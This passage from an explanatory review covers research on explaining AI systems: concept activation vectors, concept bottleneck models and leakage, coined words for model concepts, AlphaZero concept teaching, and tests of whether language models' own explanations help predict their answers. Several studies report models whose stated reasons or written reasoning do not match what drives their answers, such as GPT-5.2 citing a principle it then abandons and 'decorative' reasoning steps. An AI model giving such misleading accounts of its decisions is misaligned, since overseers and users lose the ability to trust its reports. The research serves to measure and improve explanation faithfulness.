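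A short set of examples can therefore remove the misconception the teacher expected and leave others she did not expect. She can guard against coincidences by adding ordinary cases, even if they seem to teach nothing new. But if car ownership really is correlated with income, she needs to show an applicant with a high income and no car, and she will do that only if she has thought of cars. She could rule out both age and cars by telling people that the system looks only at income, but then she would no longer be teaching by example alone.

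## Experiments with explanations in everyday concepts

Someone who learns that the loan system uses only income can predict its next decision, because she already knows what income is. Many systems have no such simple rule. A neural network might turn an application into hundreds of numbers that a loan officer can't interpret. A concept-based explanation would translate those numbers into a concept the officer understands, such as "ability to repay".

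### The case for translation

To predict a system's behaviour, a person has to remember a rule and apply it to new cases, which she can't do with hundreds of weights. Popowski and colleagues describe concepts as the building blocks of mental models.

If an explanation doesn't use concepts, readers have to supply their own. The fox heatmaps, for example, left people to guess what about the ears mattered. The feed experiment also suggested that finding the right rule is harder than applying it, and a good concept-based explanation would give people the rule. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) adds that explanations are more likely to help people learn if they fit what people already know.

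Concepts could also protect people from overfitting by giving them fewer details to consider. If someone who has seen six loan decisions considered two irrelevant yes/no details instead of 20, the chance that at least one detail fits all six decisions would fall from 47 to 6 per cent.

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, make a broader argument. They consider an explanation successful if it gives someone a mental model that the system's later behaviour does not contradict. Psychologists have found that people explain one another's behaviour with a small set of everyday ideas, known as folk concepts, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that people use the same ideas for AI. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall:

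- **Internal representation** is how the car's software interpreted the situation. It registered a speed limit of 50 km/h.
- **Representation causes** are the things in the world that led to this interpretation: a 20 km/h sign and debris on the camera.
- **External causes** affected the outcome but not the interpretation. A hidden bump threw the car off the road.
- **A contrast case** is what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have driven at 20 km/h.

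When an explanation leaves out one of these, people fill the gap themselves, often by imagining what they would have done. This is close to belief projection. Jacovi and colleagues find that common methods all leave gaps:

| Explanation | What it provides | What people may have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The part of the input that mattered | How the system interpreted that part, and what change to it would matter |
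| Similar training examples | A case for comparison | What the cases share, and how the system represents it |
| Concept activation vectors | The system's interpretation, as a concept | What in the input led to it, and what the alternative was |

An attribution might highlight "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!". A reader can't tell whether "Indian" or "fish" would have the same effect. An explanation that named a concept, such as "type of cuisine", would help. But concepts can mislead too. If an explanation attributes the label "carnivore" on a photograph of a cat to the concept "whiskers", people will assume the network responded to the cat's whiskers. It may have responded to long blades of grass instead, and if so it will do the same with grass in other photographs.

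Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that cover all the relevant folk concepts and let people test their ideas on further cases. They base their argument on research into how people explain behaviour and on invented examples like these, so it identifies likely misunderstandings but doesn't show how common they are.

### Finding a concept inside a network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a way to test whether a trained network uses a concept that a person has chosen. To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier that recognises zebras, a researcher would:

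1. Collect pictures of striped things, and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, work out whether moving its activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

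Step 4 uses a directional derivative, which measures how fast the score changes as the activations move in a given direction. If a is the photograph's activations, v the concept activation vector (scaled to length 1) and h the network's score for "zebra", then:

Sensitivity = the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The last expression multiplies each neuron's effect on the score by that neuron's component of the direction, then adds the results. Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the stripes direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the score rises by 2 for each unit of the first neuron's activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second's, the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. More "stripes" would slightly raise the network's zebra score for this photograph.

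The researcher repeats this for every zebra photograph. Ten photographs might give these results:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to stripes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The final score is the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity, which is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The score does not depend on the size of each effect, so photograph 10 counts as much as photograph 2.

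Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction and a score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check removed some results suggesting that dots mattered for zebras. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and "female" for aprons, the latter a sign of bias.

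They also compared the method with heatmaps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on them. The concept scores closely matched these measurements. Fifty online workers used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and were right only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The workers did not see the concept scores, so the experiment shows that the scores were accurate but does not test whether laypeople can use them.

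A score of 0.8 means that a little more "stripes" would raise the "zebra" score for most photographs of zebras. It doesn't show by how much, or whether the network would label a striped sofa a zebra. Someone who concludes that the network labels striped things as zebras has gone beyond the explanation. Many of the readers studied by Xuan and colleagues also went beyond the explanations they were given.

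### Building a network around concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks with the concepts built in. The first stage of the network predicts a list of concepts from the input, and the second makes the decision using only that list. Their network for knee X-rays first predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and then grades the severity of arthritis from these. A bank's network might predict "steady income", "manageable debts" and "reliable repayment" from an application, and then decide from those three.

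Developers can train the two stages in several ways. Koh and colleagues compared three of them with an ordinary network at identifying 200 species of bird, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape:

| Training | How the decision stage learns | Species identified wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the true concepts | 24.0% |
| Sequential | From the concepts the first stage predicts | 24.3% |
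| Joint | Together with the first stage, which can adjust the concepts | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | Without concepts | 17.5% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy somewhat on birds, but on X-rays all three versions did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better.

A user can also change a concept, for example by telling the system that the joint space is not narrow, and check whether it still predicts severe arthritis. This provides the contrast case that many explanations lack. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues took the corrections from the dataset's labels, so they have not yet shown that a radiologist using the system would do as well.

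The concepts also made the networks less dependent on one surface pattern, the background of the image. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63 per cent of the birds wrong, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. Each concept applied to several species, so it had appeared against several backgrounds in training.

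To predict a bottleneck model's output, however, a person has to know which concepts it will detect as well as how it combines them. The bird models got about 3 per cent of concepts wrong, or three or four of the 112 for each photograph. Someone who correctly sees a black wing may not realise that the model has detected a brown one.

### Predicting outputs from concepts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether concepts help people predict how a classifier labels scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. The explanations gave each concept a positive or negative weight. One explanation of "bedroom" used 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

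The researchers recruited 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning, and showed each of them ten photographs. Three groups saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those they could see in the photograph. As they ticked, the software added up the concepts' weights for each of four possible scenes. Participants then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

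| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60% | 12 seconds |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. The small advantage of concepts over examples, 65 against 60 per cent, could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points if the groups were about equal in size.

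The comparison also favoured concepts in two ways. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the weights gave the classifier's real answer, so anyone who ticked the right boxes would have been correct every time. They also calculated the concept groups' accuracy from the highest total, which the software had worked out. Accuracy fell 35 percentage points short of perfect only because people ticked the wrong boxes. People may have learned nothing about the classifier that they could apply without the software. Because every group saw an explanation, we also don't know whether concepts or examples helped at all.

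The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts, whereas existing methods may use more than 1,000. Of the participants, 82 per cent preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64, although more concepts made the explanation correct more often. Participants predicted about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8, so the recommended maximum isn't a point at which people become unable to predict. Accuracy probably held steady because the later concepts had such small weights that missing them rarely changed the answer. People who had to add up the weights in their heads could presumably manage far fewer concepts.

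Tests like this are expensive to run with people, and many researchers now use language models as the readers instead. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can complete the test without using the explanation.

### Detecting bias from concepts

An explanation might help people predict a system without showing them that it relies on something it should ignore. For example, an applicant who knows that a bank's system favours "settled" people may predict its decisions well without knowing whether "settled" includes living in a particular district, which an auditor needs to know.

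*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) cites several studies in which concept-based explanations helped people notice that an image classifier relied on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on a medical scan. A watermark is easy to isolate and obviously has nothing to do with disease. Müller and Klausing wanted to know whether people would also notice an irrelevant feature that was part of a complex scene.

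In one experiment, 59 people saw photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's decision about whether the situation was dangerous. Five other photographs explained the decision by showing what the AI treated as similar. The person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing were relevant to danger, but the background was not. Each feature either matched the original photograph in all five explanatory photographs, which implied that the AI had used it, or matched in only two or three. In 128 trials, participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

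| Feature | Average rating when it always matched | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People valued the relevant features, and valued distance most. But they should have given the AI lower ratings for always matching the background, because an AI that relies on the background may fail somewhere else. The small difference in the last row goes the other way and could be chance. Forty of the 59 participants rated the two kinds of background within five points of each other, 14 preferred a constant background and five preferred a varied one. When the distance varied, the AI seemed to be ignoring the most important feature, yet people gave it significantly higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

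A training video had warned participants that explanatory photographs could be too similar and that this raised doubts about how the AI would cope with new images. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants replaced the hard question of whether the AI was using the background with the easier one of whether the background mattered to danger, decided that it didn't, and ignored it.

An earlier study, Müller's *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found a related problem. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, some explanations showed people doing various things on the tracks, which suggested a useful general concept. Others showed everyone doing the same wrong thing, such as standing instead of walking. Participants rated both kinds equally badly and preferred explanations that showed people walking.

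People may have noticed the repeated background and not minded it, so these ratings don't prove that they missed it. Participants also didn't have to predict what the AI would decide if the same trespasser stood in front of a different building, which would have shown whether they understood that the background mattered. The explanation contained no named concept, so the participants, who were novices, had to work one out from five photographs. This left them with the same problem of generalising from examples that translation is supposed to solve. A written explanation such as "the AI used the buildings in the background" might have worked better.

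Specialists may do better too. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues applied their method to a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The method gave one kind of aneurysm a high score for mild disease, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade, and the network often rated mild cases as too severe. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight. Unlike a patient, she knew which signs belonged to which grade.

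### Familiar words that don't fit

One objection to translation is that a familiar word may not match what the system computes. Specialists can overfit when they name a network's features, and the choice of labelled pictures can have a similar effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two standard collections of labelled pictures. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but were "plaything" and "road" with the other. Of 123 neurons labelled using both collections, 60 received very different labels, such as "chair" from one and "horse" from the other. Concept activation vectors for the same word also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average similarity below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical.

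The named concepts may also be harder for a network to recognise than the thing they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" with toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The classifier therefore probably didn't recognise the room by first identifying a bathtub, though a reader would naturally assume it did.

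Building the concepts into the network doesn't entirely solve this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) traced the predicted concepts back to the input and found they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The concepts can also carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the bank's network scores "steady income" from 0 to 1, and gives 0.81 to applicants from one district and 0.82 to those from another. The decision stage could use this difference to favour one district, while applicants from both would be told they have a steady income. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two proposed remedies: training the stages separately and allowing only yes or no for each concept.

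Defenders of translation can reply that a label can be useful without being perfect. If "ability to repay" correctly predicts 90 per cent of the bank's decisions, it may help applicants much more than a faithful printout of the network. Researchers can measure how well the label matches the decisions on new cases, and Koh and colleagues treat accurate concepts as a condition for trusting a bottleneck model. This reply is good as long as the new cases are varied enough, because, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned a spurious pattern can still score well if the test cases share it.

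Popowski and colleagues point out that two users may also understand the same concept differently, while a third may never have heard of it. One applicant might think that "ability to repay" means a high income, and another that it means few debts. Each will then predict from her own idea of the concept, so translating explanations into everyday concepts can bring back belief projection. The disagreements will mostly concern borderline applicants, who have the most reason to want a prediction. Even with ordinary objects, people in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues who were given only eight concepts missed more than a quarter of those that the dataset recorded as present.

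The obvious remedy is to define the word, perhaps with a few borderline examples. The bank could explain that an applicant counts as able to repay if her monthly income is at least three times her repayments. But then the definition tells her what to calculate, and the familiar phrase mainly helps her remember it. For a concept such as toxicity, which nobody can reduce to a formula, developers would need to check how closely people's judgements match the system's, and choose another concept if the match is poor.

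### Concepts without a name

Some of a system's concepts may have no everyday equivalent. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin new words for them. A familiar word such as "sentiment" encourages people to assume that the network's concept matches their own, while a new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. A good new word would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often, and people could combine it with words they already know.

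Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may always be possible to use a longer description in ordinary language instead of a new word, but think this would often be too cumbersome, like describing a house every time you mention one. They also expect the concepts of AI systems that outperform people to diverge from human ones, because such systems will do things that people don't yet know how to do. Others expect AI systems to come to share human concepts as they improve.

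Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it, using pairs of better and worse responses. The rest of the model stays the same. They tried three words on Gemma, a Google model:

- A word for obeying length limits made it meet many limits that it had never met when asked in plain English.
- A word for variety helped it guess a number between 1 and 9. It had kept choosing 5 or 7, and would have found the right number only about 20 per cent of the time even after 100 guesses.
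- A word for the model's own idea of a good answer produced responses that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when the researchers asked for the opposite.

The first two words convey human ideas to the model, and only the last conveys one of the model's ideas to people. In all three cases, the researchers measured how the model responded, not whether learning the word helped people predict the model. A layperson would still have to learn the word's meaning from examples, and could overfit to them.

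The model might define the word for her. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) found that models can describe such words in plain language, and that putting the description into a prompt can produce the same behaviour as the word. But some descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", which had the right effect on a model although people could see no connection. A description can therefore reproduce the behaviour and still be useless to a human reader.

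The best evidence that people can learn unnamed concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its network that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI and that contained something missing from human games. They then tried to teach these to four grandmasters, among the strongest players in the world.

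The grandmasters first chose moves in puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so this was also a test of forward simulation. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

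| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before teaching to 24 after. On one concept, improving one's own position while restricting the opponent, a grandmaster went from none out of four to two. The teaching seems not to have conveyed another concept, valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before teaching but missed AlphaZero's move in a later one.

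The improvement is encouraging, but the grandmasters may not have learned the particular concepts. The puzzles varied in difficulty, so the final ones may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves.

The study provides even less evidence about laypeople. Its participants were experts, chosen because they could recognise patterns in a few positions without needing words for them. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes one concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and notes that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. A beginner could understand that description and still not know which piece to move.

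*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Translation into human concepts may therefore work for much of what a system does and fail where the system differs most from people.

### Translating a system or designing it to be predictable

Developers can choose a concept first and build the system to follow it, instead of translating a finished system into one. Popowski and colleagues recommend this approach, and suggest testing before launch whether an algorithm's concept is available, compact and aligned for its intended audience. Their toxicity ranking shows that people can predict such a system without any explanation. This approach also fits a long-standing recommendation that software designers decide what mental model users should have and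 convey it through the product.

With translation, the bank would keep its existing network and tell applicants that it assesses their ability to repay. To design for prediction, the bank would instead build a system that actually approves people whose income is at least three times their repayments, or train a network to match loan officers' judgements of who can repay. A short explanation of either of these new systems would be less likely to mislead, because the system was built to fit the explanation.

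Designing a system around familiar concepts may make it less accurate, as it did for birds but not for X-rays. Koh and colleagues' method also needs training data that people have labelled with the concepts. If the chosen concepts leave out something important, developers may be tempted to let the network use the original input as well. This can restore accuracy, but users can then no longer tell what changing one concept would do. Developers also could not have built AlphaZero's best ideas into it as familiar concepts, because people didn't have those ideas yet.

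Studies with people so far don't show which approach helps more. Popowski and colleagues tested systems that followed familiar concepts but gave no explanations, while Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a classifier that wasn't built around the concepts used to explain it. In a direct comparison, one group would get the bank's existing system, a second would get the same system with a concept-based explanation, and a third would get a system designed to follow the concept. All three would see the same number of decisions and then predict new ones, including some for high earners with heavy debts, for whom "ability to repay" and a simple income rule lead to different answers.

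## Language models' own explanations, and simulated readers

A language model can explain its answers in everyday words, so nobody has to translate its workings into concepts first. Researchers can therefore test directly whether familiar language is enough, by checking whether people who read a model's explanation of one answer get better at predicting its other answers.

### Inferring one answer from another

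Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, but later researchers have built on the method:

1. The model answers a yes/no question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write ten altered questions that the explanation might help someone to answer.
3. Three people read the explanation and infer the model's answer to each altered question. They may use common sense. If the model has written that omnivores can use chopsticks, for example, they can infer that it will say yes for pigs. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, they say so, and the researchers leave the question out.
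4. The model answers the altered questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the inferences.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows are invented examples of how the scoring works.

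| Altered question | Reader's inference | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni pizza in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Is bacon a common breakfast food in Morocco? | No | No | Right |
| Does it snow in Casablanca? | Cannot tell | – | Left out |

Precision is the share of inferences that match the model's answers, here two out of three, or 67 per cent. Generality measures how varied the questions are that the explanation lets people answer:

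Generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these questions

One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words like "is" and "in". The first two questions share three words out of seven, so their similarity is 0.43, and neither shares any words with the third. The average over the three pairs is 0.14, so generality is 0.86.

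On general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. Precision did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer and justifications written afterwards. The test could detect bad explanations, because precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent when Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers they had rejected.

People also rated how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and logic. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). The Casablanca explanation, for example, was sensible but led readers to the wrong answer about pork belly. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the model easier to predict.

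The study did not measure how well people would have predicted the same answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80 per cent doesn't show that the explanations helped.

### What explanations added for people

Hong and Roth made this comparison in January 2026, using the same collection of general-knowledge questions. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first seeing only its answer to the original question, then also its explanation. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of altered questions. For the other four, the researchers changed one aspect of the original question at a time, following a theory of how people cooperate in conversation.

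| Alteration | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by language models (three sets) | – | 53% | 53% |
| A changed assumption | France has a president, not a king | 36% | 40% |
| A substituted word | "Sports car" for "car" | 76% | 80% |
| A changed quantity | "Some birds" for "all birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | The pet in question is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
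| All seven sets | – | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test for it, and a difference this small could easily be chance. The students also saw each question a second time when they got the explanation, so some of the gain may come from the second look. Meanwhile, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

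Most of the students used language models often, though few knew much about explainable AI. Their written comments suggest that explanations helped some of them, who applied a criterion the model had stated. For example, GPT-4 mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheap lunches, and one student inferred that the model would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another student predicted correctly at first, but changed the prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The comparison was persuasive but did not determine the model's next answer.

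Explanations often failed to cover the condition that the altered question changed. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, citing their shape and weight, their purpose as awards and the damage they would suffer. The altered question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the first reason but not the others, and even a reader who fully understands the explanation can't tell which reason mattered.

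Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models acting as judges. The gains looked much larger than the students', at about 31 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and 15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1. But the students had to choose yes or no, while the judges could also decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. Explanations made the judges decline less often.

Here are the results for GPT-4.1 when it judged GPT-4's after-the-fact explanations on questions written by GPT-4:

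| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Made a guess | 74.5% | 91.0% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 62.2% | 80.7% |
| Correct, when it guessed | 83.5% | 88.6% |

With explanations, the judge's accuracy rose by 18.5 points over all questions, but by only 5 points on the questions where it made a guess. If it had tossed a coin each time it declined, it would have scored about 75 per cent without explanations and 85 per cent with them. That ten-point gain is still larger than the students' but much smaller than 18.5 points.

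### Results for newer models

The best evidence for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases were short profiles from which the model predicted, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave a company. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation of that first answer.

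This design avoids a problem with open-ended questions. Suppose a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights, and the altered question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. A reader may understand the reasoning and still not know what weight the model will assign to a dollar bill. The profiles give the reader all the relevant details.

Explanations from every model improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Mayne and colleagues also express the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

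Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for instance, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. The normalised gains in the study ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This comparison controls for the possibility that any sensible explanation helps by reminding a predictor of relevant facts. The extra benefit suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

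However, in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who took the stated principle as a rule would have predicted that it would choose to continue again.

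Tests of behaviour that nobody had planted or chosen in advance are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched models' responses to real users' prompts for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of random-number code could produce. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could produce. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

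A capable language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits would change such behaviour. It did no better when it could use any of three tools that describe the target model's activations in ordinary language. This tests whether putting a model's internals into words is enough, although the descriptions are not self-explanations. They almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but one tool's descriptions identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that made a difference. A person who read "parameter names" and "range of values" would still have to guess how they were connected.

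Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including ones from a different source of prompts. Training them to write open-ended explanations had weaker, mixed results. A model may therefore get better at answering "would this change your answer?" without getting much better at explaining itself.

The positive and negative results come from different tasks. Mayne and colleagues used cases with a short list of meaningful details, much like loan applications, so an explanation can name the ones that matter. In the code example, the cause was something few people would think of. Both studies used language models to make the predictions, so neither shows how much the explanations would help people.

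### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. People may misjudge which parts of this reasoning mattered, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this on 80 people with university degrees, using two models' solutions to 15 simple maths problems.

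The researchers removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the model had depended on the one they removed. Participants saw the later sentence, four earlier ones, and how the rewritten sentence would begin. They had to pick the earlier sentence that the later one depended on.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. For the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," the correct answer was the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though an obvious choice is the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint. Without the remark, the model began considering what to find first.

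People were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody reached 50 per cent, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a difference. Participants had some ideas in common about how the reasoning worked, since at least half of them chose the same sentence on half the questions. But the popular choice was right on only about 40 per cent of those questions. For one of the models, Qwen3, people scored 21 per cent, worse than guessing, so the text seems to have led them to the wrong sentences.

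This test is harder than predicting a model's answer, and may matter less to a layperson, who could misjudge how every sentence depends on earlier ones and still predict the answer. Removing a sentence could change how the model worked without changing its result. In another problem, a model had to find a quarter of 16 and wrote that 16 divided by 4 is 4. Without an earlier sentence, it began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which gives the same number.

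*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a measure closer to what a user needs to know. It slightly changes the numbers in a reasoning step, prompts the model to answer immediately, and checks whether the answer changes. The paper calls steps with little effect "decorative". If people could not tell decorative steps from those that determine the answer, they would have good reason not to base predictions on the reasoning they read.

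### Language models as simulated readers

Some evidence supports using language models as readers in place of people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as often as people agreed with one another. But in Hong and Roth's study, the weaker judge's predictions matched the students' only about 60 per cent of the time, and the stronger judge's matched 57 per cent of the time. Random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement.

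A more basic problem is that a simulated reader may not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, examined tests in which a language model predicts how a simpler program has classified texts, such as short biographies sorted by profession. The researchers balanced the test so that the program had classified half the texts correctly, which meant that a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent.

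Yet simulators scored above 70 per cent on several sets of texts when they had only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the program's behaviour. Even if they matched all the program's correct answers, they must also have matched at least 40 per cent of its mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. This resembles belief projection, in that the simulator makes its own judgement, which happens to match the program's.

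Adding explanations changed few predictions. Concepts, highlighted words and written reasons each improved predictions slightly for three of the four simulators. For one group of biographies, one method explained "dentist" with concepts such as dentistry and teeth, while another gave a concept about professors and scholarship that counted against "dentist". Predictions were 71 per cent accurate with either method. Telling the simulator to imitate the program generally made its predictions worse.

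An obvious remedy is to hide the category names, so that "dentist" becomes "Class 1" and the simulator can't rely on what it knows about dentists. But then an explanation can score well just by revealing the hidden name. The researchers tested an empty explanation that did only this, and it beat every real method. They recommend several controls:

- Include many cases that the program gets wrong, as Hase and Bansal did in their tests with people.
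- When category names are hidden, compare each method with an explanation that only gives them away.
- Use several simulators, because one of the four responded differently from the rest.

Simulators may still make some use of explanations. Gains were clearest for texts that were hard to classify, such as comments that might express either anger or annoyance, where the simulator's own knowledge was less useful.

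This doubt applies less to Mayne and colleagues' results, because they measured the gain over predictions made without explanations and compared each model's explanations with those of other models. Their simulators learned something from the explanations, but people may learn less from them, or something different.

### Cognitive models of readers

Another kind of simulated reader imitates how people think, including their limited memory and patience. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, started by listening to 20 students think aloud as they predicted an AI's classifications of things like wines, each described by five details. Some saw how important each detail had been. Others also saw which way it had pushed the prediction. The students used four strategies:

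- They watched a few details that seemed to matter in general, and ignored the explanation.
- They looked at the details marked as most important and recalled similar cases.
- They added up the evidence for each answer.
- They looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the details themselves. One student decided that the wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher score than alcohol.

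The researchers turned each strategy into a small program. In most of them, the simulated person remembers earlier cases and gives each one a weight, which is larger for cases that are similar and recent:

Weight = e^(−α × distance) / √(time since the case)

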